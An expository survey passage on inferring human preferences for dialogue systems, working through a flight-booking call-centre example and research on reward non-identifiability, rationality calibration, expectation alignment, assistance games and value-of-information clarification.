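*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves a general version of this problem. It describes a person by a reward function R and a planner, which turns that reward into behaviour and includes the person's biases, forgetfulness and false beliefs. We can count an operator's hearing as part of the planner, because it affects how a wish for correct tickets turns into actions. An explanation of the behaviour is then a pair of one planner and one reward that together produce it.

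For an operator who books without asking, these pairs all fit:

- The operator wants callers to get the right ticket and hears them well.
- The operator values each action they took for its own sake, at 1 point each, and always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
- The operator dislikes each of those actions and always takes the worst one available.
- The operator has no preferences and would do the same under any reward.

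Behaviour alone rules out no reward, because for any behaviour there is a planner that produces it whatever the reward is. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the analyst already knows exactly what the person would do in every situation, so more recordings would not help. They also use an earlier result to show that, for any policy the machine adopts, some reward that fits the behaviour makes the policy's loss at least half the worst possible loss.

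Scientists usually deal with such ambiguity by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation, and argue that this preference makes the problem worse. Every explanation has to reproduce the behaviour, so its program can't be much shorter than a program for the behaviour alone. The last three explanations in the list add only a few instructions to that minimum, while a realistic explanation needs many more to specify the strength of each of the person's biases. Reversing both the reward and the planner also takes very little extra code, so a preference for simplicity cannot distinguish what a person wants from the opposite.

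The argument depends on using a reasonable programming language, since one could invent a language in which the realistic explanation is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that realistic explanations are complex, and support this with examples instead of a proof. In one example, irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine, and an accurate planner would have to include this difference.

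In a call centre, the strangest explanations are easy to dismiss because nobody seriously believes that operators want callers to fly to the wrong city. Armstrong and Mindermann call this kind of assumption normative, meaning that it concerns what people want or what counts as rational, and that observing behaviour cannot establish it. They accept that inverse reinforcement learning can work well on a clearly specified problem. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) gives a large example, in which researchers inferred route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16% to 24%. But ruling out absurd wishes still leaves the four rows of the table above, all of which describe a sensible operator. To choose among them, the analyst needs information about hearing.

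### Fixing one unknown to measure the other

One way to get this information is to give operators a task whose reward the analyst already knows. Suppose a company runs test calls in which a right ticket earns the operator 20 points and a wrong one loses 20, and varies the stated penalty for asking a question. An operator who stops asking and books immediately once the penalty reaches 0.4 points is acting as though they hear 99% of cities correctly, because the 40-point difference between a right and a wrong ticket, multiplied by a 1% chance of mishearing, is 0.4. The analyst can then use that 99% estimate to interpret ordinary calls, where the penalty is unknown.

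*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) makes the same general point about behaviour and describes earlier studies that worked this way. It reports that some researchers used tasks with known rewards to estimate how randomly people choose and what they believe about the effects of their actions. Others assumed that drivers do not want to hit obstacles and used that assumption to estimate how skilled they were at driving.

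Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2023), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, tested how much such a calibration helps. They gave people four known reward functions, asked for feedback five times on each, and chose the α that best explained the answers. The feedback was demonstrations, comparisons between two courses of action, or decisions about when to stop a robot. The main simulations used small grid worlds where the reward depended on the colours of the squares. When the simulated people made many mistakes, the fitted α gave much better estimates of new rewards than the common default of 1. It also helped when their mistakes followed a pattern, such as giving too little weight to later rewards.

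Ghosal and colleagues found that overestimating α does more harm than underestimating it. If a person makes a mistake, the probability the model assigns to the true reward shrinks exponentially as α grows, so an analyst who trusts operators too much can become confident in a wrong answer. But α represents an operator's inconsistency, not their hearing, so even a correct α does not make up for a wrong p.

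The wizard experiments that reduced the operator's abilities suggest another test. If the operator's hearing falls from 99% to 95%, and the share of calls booked at once falls from 62% to 30%, only an α of 0.85 and a penalty of 1 fit both results. An analyst who knows that hearing fell by four points, but not the level it fell from, can still work out α but not the penalty.

Existing records may also contain the missing number. If a company logs the tickets that customers later change because of a wrong city, it can estimate how often operators who booked immediately were right. This measures their actual accuracy, but their choices depend on how accurate they believe they are, and the library wizards showed that people can be overconfident. Test calls measure that belief more directly, as long as the operators care about the test score.

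### Estimating the reward and the beliefs together

Economists have worked on a related problem since the 1980s. Rawat and Rust explain that, in economic models of repeated choice, people always take the action that is best for them, but the researcher can't see all of their reasons. Their choices therefore look random to the researcher. Under standard assumptions, the resulting formula is the same as the one for a noisily rational operator, so the same randomness can be attributed to either mistakes or private information.

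The standard model doesn't fit the private information an operator gets from hearing the caller. It treats private information as a new random amount added to the value of each action at every step, with no effect on what happens next. But an operator who hears "Boston" knows something that stays true for the whole call and determines whether the ticket will be right.

Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, estimate the expert's reward and the expert's beliefs at the same time. The beliefs take the form of a model M, which gives the probability of each next state s′ after action a in state s. The method looks for the reward R and the model M that score highest on this objective:

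maximise over R and M: average of [ log π(a | s; R, M) + λ · log M(s′ | s, a) ]

The first term is high if an expert with this reward and these beliefs would probably have acted as the real one did. The second is high if the beliefs agree with what happened in the recordings. The analyst sets λ (lambda) according to how accurate they think the expert's beliefs are. The algorithm repeats three steps:

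1. It improves the policy for the current reward and beliefs.
2. It raises the reward where the expert's actions lead and lowers it where the policy's own actions lead.
3. It adjusts the beliefs so that the expert's actions look more worthwhile, while λ keeps them close to the recorded events.

Without the second term, the algorithm cannot distinguish an action taken for a high reward from one taken because of a false belief. Someone may walk towards a door because there is something valuable behind it, or because they wrongly believe that the door is a quick way to something valuable.

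Wei and colleagues illustrated this in a grid of 25 squares, using 100 recordings of an expert who walked from one corner to the opposite one. Only the far corner had any value. With λ at 0.001, the algorithm assigned 21% of the estimated value to that corner. It also inferred that the expert believed in diagonal shortcuts, which the rules did not allow. With λ at 0.5, the share rose to 43% and the algorithm inferred fewer such shortcuts. An older method, which estimates the world first and the reward afterwards, reached 36%. On simulated robots that run, hop or walk, with ten expert recordings each, the two versions of the new method did better than the existing algorithms in six of nine settings.

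These experiments involved no dialogue, and the expert and the analyst always had the same view of the current state and could differ only in their beliefs about what would happen next. Applying the method to calls would therefore need care. Suppose the recordings contain the recogniser's text, the operator's action and whether the ticket was right. Bookings made at once turn out right about 99% of the time, so with a high λ the method attributes accurate beliefs to the operator and estimates the penalty sensibly. But the machine must not adopt those beliefs, because it does not hear callers as well as the operator did.

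### A question the expert never asked

Even if the analyst knows what the operator heard, the calls may contain little evidence about questions, because an operator who hears everything never needs to ask any. Vuorio and colleagues, whose tiger puzzle showed how badly imitation can fail in this situation, propose a three-phase fix.

The first phase infers a reward from the expert's actions, assuming the expert knew the hidden fact. In the puzzle, opening the left door counts as evidence that the expert wanted gold and knew where it was. In the second phase, the analyst lists the actions that could reveal the hidden fact, such as listening at the doors, and states the likely penalty for each. The third phase computes the best policy for a machine that starts without knowing the hidden fact, updates its beliefs after each observation and can choose to gather information.

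A separate experiment shows why the first phase has to allow for the expert's knowledge. The expert took a route with a penalty only when a better route was closed, and the better route was usually closed. An algorithm that ignored the closures inferred a reward that favoured the penalised route even when the better one was open. When the algorithm took the closures into account, the resulting policy did as well as one trained on the true reward.

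The result in the two-city call depends mostly on the second phase. The operator's actions show that right tickets are good and wrong ones are bad, but the analyst supplies the penalty for asking a question. Only the average of the analyst's estimates affects the policy. If the analyst considers every penalty from 0 to 20 equally likely, the average is 10 and a machine that hears 70% of cities will ask. If the range is 0 to 30, the average is 15 and the machine won't ask.

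Vuorio and colleagues acknowledge that the problem is unsolvable without such a prior estimate. In their tiger experiments, the machine at first chose a door at random when it had no estimate. Raising the value of listening made it listen longer, and at the highest value it kept listening and never opened a door. In a larger maze, given to the machine as an image, a middle range of values produced about the same behaviour as a hand-written reward.

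All the tests were in small artificial worlds. The researchers gave the algorithm the correct rule for inferring the hidden fact, and they knew which actions were safe to explore. Knowing the safe actions is less of a problem in dialogue than in robotics, because a company could easily list its confirming questions. The designer still has to guess the penalty, but only for actions that the operator never demonstrated.

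### When the owner's reward rests on a mistaken belief

People who write a reward by hand also rely on their beliefs about the machine. In *Expectation Alignment*, Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024) describe a supervisor who wants a robot to press the safe one of two switches but has confused them. Any reward that makes sense to the supervisor will send the robot to the unsafe switch, and a reward that sends it to the safe one will look wrong to the supervisor. Mechergui and Sreedharan therefore treat the stated reward as evidence of what the person expects to happen, and try to satisfy those expectations.

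Imagine that the owner of the flight system believes its speech recognition is perfect. Wrong tickets then seem impossible, so the owner sets no penalty for them and gives 20 points for any ticket and −1 for a question. A machine that maximises this reward never confirms the city. Mechergui and Sreedharan's algorithm would proceed differently:

1. It works out the best policies in the world as the owner imagines it.
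2. It lists the outcomes that none of these policies reaches, here a wrong ticket and a question to the caller. The owner may want to avoid these.
3. It lists the outcomes that all of them reach, here a right ticket. The owner may want these.
4. It looks for a policy that meets all these expectations in the real world. If there is none, it asks the owner about an expectation that causes the conflict, and tries again.

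The machine cannot avoid both wrong tickets and asking callers questions, so it might ask the owner whether it has to avoid the questions. If the owner says no, it can confirm the city with every caller.

Mechergui and Sreedharan tested the algorithm on five kinds of grid world, with between 9 and 144 squares. None involved dialogue. The algorithm asked between 1.4 and 14.25 questions per problem on average, and the largest grids took up to about four minutes. A simplified version of an earlier method, which cannot ask questions, broke between 0.9 and 6 expectations on average. The new algorithm is guaranteed to break none, but only if it has a correct description of what the person believes, which the experiments supplied. The tested version also handles only outcomes that must never happen or must happen sometimes. On a noisy line, where the machine can mishear even a "yes", no useful policy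 can guarantee that there will never be a wrong ticket.

Ratings raise the same issue. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) examines when a model of the rater's beliefs is enough to recover what the rater values. The model is enough if any two rewards that would produce the same ratings also agree on the real value of every outcome. Suppose a user gives a thumbs-up to a booking that was never made. A developer who knows the user believed it was made can infer that the user values bookings, and give no reward for the false claim. But if users never form a belief about whether an assistant has passed on their personal data, their ratings cannot show how much they would mind.

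### Letting the machine ask about the reward

The methods so far mostly infer what someone wanted from existing evidence. Unlike most machines, a dialogue system can also ask. Whether it has a reason to ask depends on how the designer sets up the problem.

In an assistance game, a person and a machine act in the same environment and receive the same reward, but only the person knows what it depends on. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, trace the idea to work published in 2014 and 2016. The machine's objective is the usual discounted sum, with an extra unknown θ (theta) that stands for the person's goal:

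E[ Σₜ γᵗ · R(sₜ, person's action, machine's action; θ) ]

If the designer supplies a model of how people with each goal behave, the game becomes a POMDP, the kind of problem the early dialogue systems solved. The belief state now covers what the person values as well as what they said.

Suppose a caller wants to fly to Boston, and the machine can book a cheap flight with a stop or an expensive direct one. The right kind of flight is worth 20 to the caller and the other kind 8. The machine thinks there is a 60% chance that this caller prefers the cheap one, and a question again has a penalty of 1 and always gets a clear answer. The two options are worth:

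act now: maxₐ Σ b(θ) · R(a, θ) = 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 8 = 15.2

ask first: Σ b(θ) · maxₐ R(a, θ) − c = 20 − 1 = 19

Asking lets the machine choose the best flight for each kind of caller, instead of one flight for both. The gain from asking, before subtracting the penalty, is the value of the information, which is 4.8 here. Asking is worthwhile until the machine is about 92% sure of the caller's preference.

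If a developer has averaged over callers in advance and fixed the reward at 15.2 for the cheap flight and 12.8 for the direct one, asking callers what they value can't change these numbers. The value of the information is therefore zero, and the machine will book the cheap flight for everyone without asking. A machine with a fixed reward may still ask which city the caller said, because the city affects the reward it expects.

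Laidlaw and colleagues see a similar problem in how chat assistants are usually trained. They argue that rewarding single replies for high ratings discourages an assistant from asking clarifying questions, because a question helps only in a later turn.

Solving assistance games is hard, and most earlier studies had about ten possible goals or fewer. Laidlaw and colleagues built a game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, in which an assistant helps a player build a house in a version of Minecraft without being given the design. Each correct block earns 1 point and each wrong one loses 1. Their algorithm trains a neural network to predict the player's next actions and the rewards, then searches through possible sequences of moves.

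| Assistant | Share of the house completed | Player's building actions | Share built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| Best version of a standard learning method | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

These figures come from a simulated player. The standard method mostly learned that placing blocks tends to lose points, so it built very little. In a separate study with real people, the new assistant also significantly reduced the number of actions they needed, and they rated it nearly as helpful as an expert human. When it built walls too high and a player removed one of the extra blocks, it removed the rest of them.

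The assistant learned from what players did, without talking to them, so the experiment supports the general approach more than its use in dialogue. The training also relied on knowing the finished house, which let the program score every block. Developers of a call system rarely have such a record of what each caller wanted.

Armstrong and Mindermann's result also applies to an assistance game, because the designer has to supply the model of how people behave, which serves as the planner. If callers in that model always object to mistakes, the machine will treat silence as approval. In the wizard experiments, however, most callers who encountered a mistake did not clearly object.

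### Language models that choose when to ask

Recent language models make it possible to apply this reasoning to ordinary conversation, where nobody can list all the possible goals. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, developed a method called REVOIR that needs no extra training. Before each reply, the system goes through these steps:

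1. A language model proposes several things the user might mean and scores how well each fits the conversation.
2. It proposes several actions and scores them against each possible meaning.
3. It proposes several questions, simulates the user's answer to each, and estimates how much better the next action would then be.
4. The system asks the best question if its value, minus the cost of asking and answering, is higher than the value of acting now. Otherwise it acts.

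Many earlier systems chose the question that would most reduce their uncertainty, and kept asking until they were confident enough. Such a system may ask whether a caller is travelling for work or pleasure. The answer removes a lot of uncertainty but may not affect the ticket, and in that case REVOIR would give the question no value.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested REVOIR on ambiguous factual questions and on planning household tasks to suit a person's preferences. In the household tasks, REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained to ask clarifying questions, while asking roughly a fifth as many questions. It also did around 6% better than a system that always asked. Models that relied on general step-by-step reasoning were worse at judging when to ask, and they asked for less clarification as their reasoning effort increased.

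In one version of the factual task, the user could correct a wrong answer. REVOIR then often inferred that asking a question had no advantage over answering and waiting for a correction. This is reasonable if corrections are easy and reliable, but that is not guaranteed in a telephone system. Suppose a system recognizes 70% of cities correctly and reads out flights without asking the caller to confirm the city, and each correction by the caller subtracts 2 points. If callers correct every mistake, this scores 19.4 on average, slightly more than the 19 for asking first. If they correct only half, it scores 13.7. The two approaches would be equal if callers corrected about 96.5% of mistakes.

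Another language model played the users in these experiments. REVOIR's internal model of the user differed from the one that produced the answers, which makes the test more realistic, but real people may still answer less clearly or lose patience. Users can also set the penalty that the method applies to asking a question. This is better than a penalty that a developer fixes for everyone, but few users will know what number to enter.

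Developers can also train a model to ask better questions. In *Socratic Students* (2025), a student model asks a stronger teacher model questions over five turns. Training favours whichever of two questions leads to better results on reasoning problems, so nobody has to judge the questions themselves. The approach could suit troubleshooting, where a good question helps to find the fault. However, operators can tire of answering questions, unlike a teacher model, and the student learns to ask for help with a problem, not about what someone wants.

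Both experiments used text that arrived exactly as written. On the telephone, the list of possible meanings would also have to include words the caller might have said but the recogniser missed. A question such as "Did you say Boston, and is price more important than time?" could then settle both what the caller said and what they want in one turn, although an answer of just "yes" might not make clear which part the caller meant.
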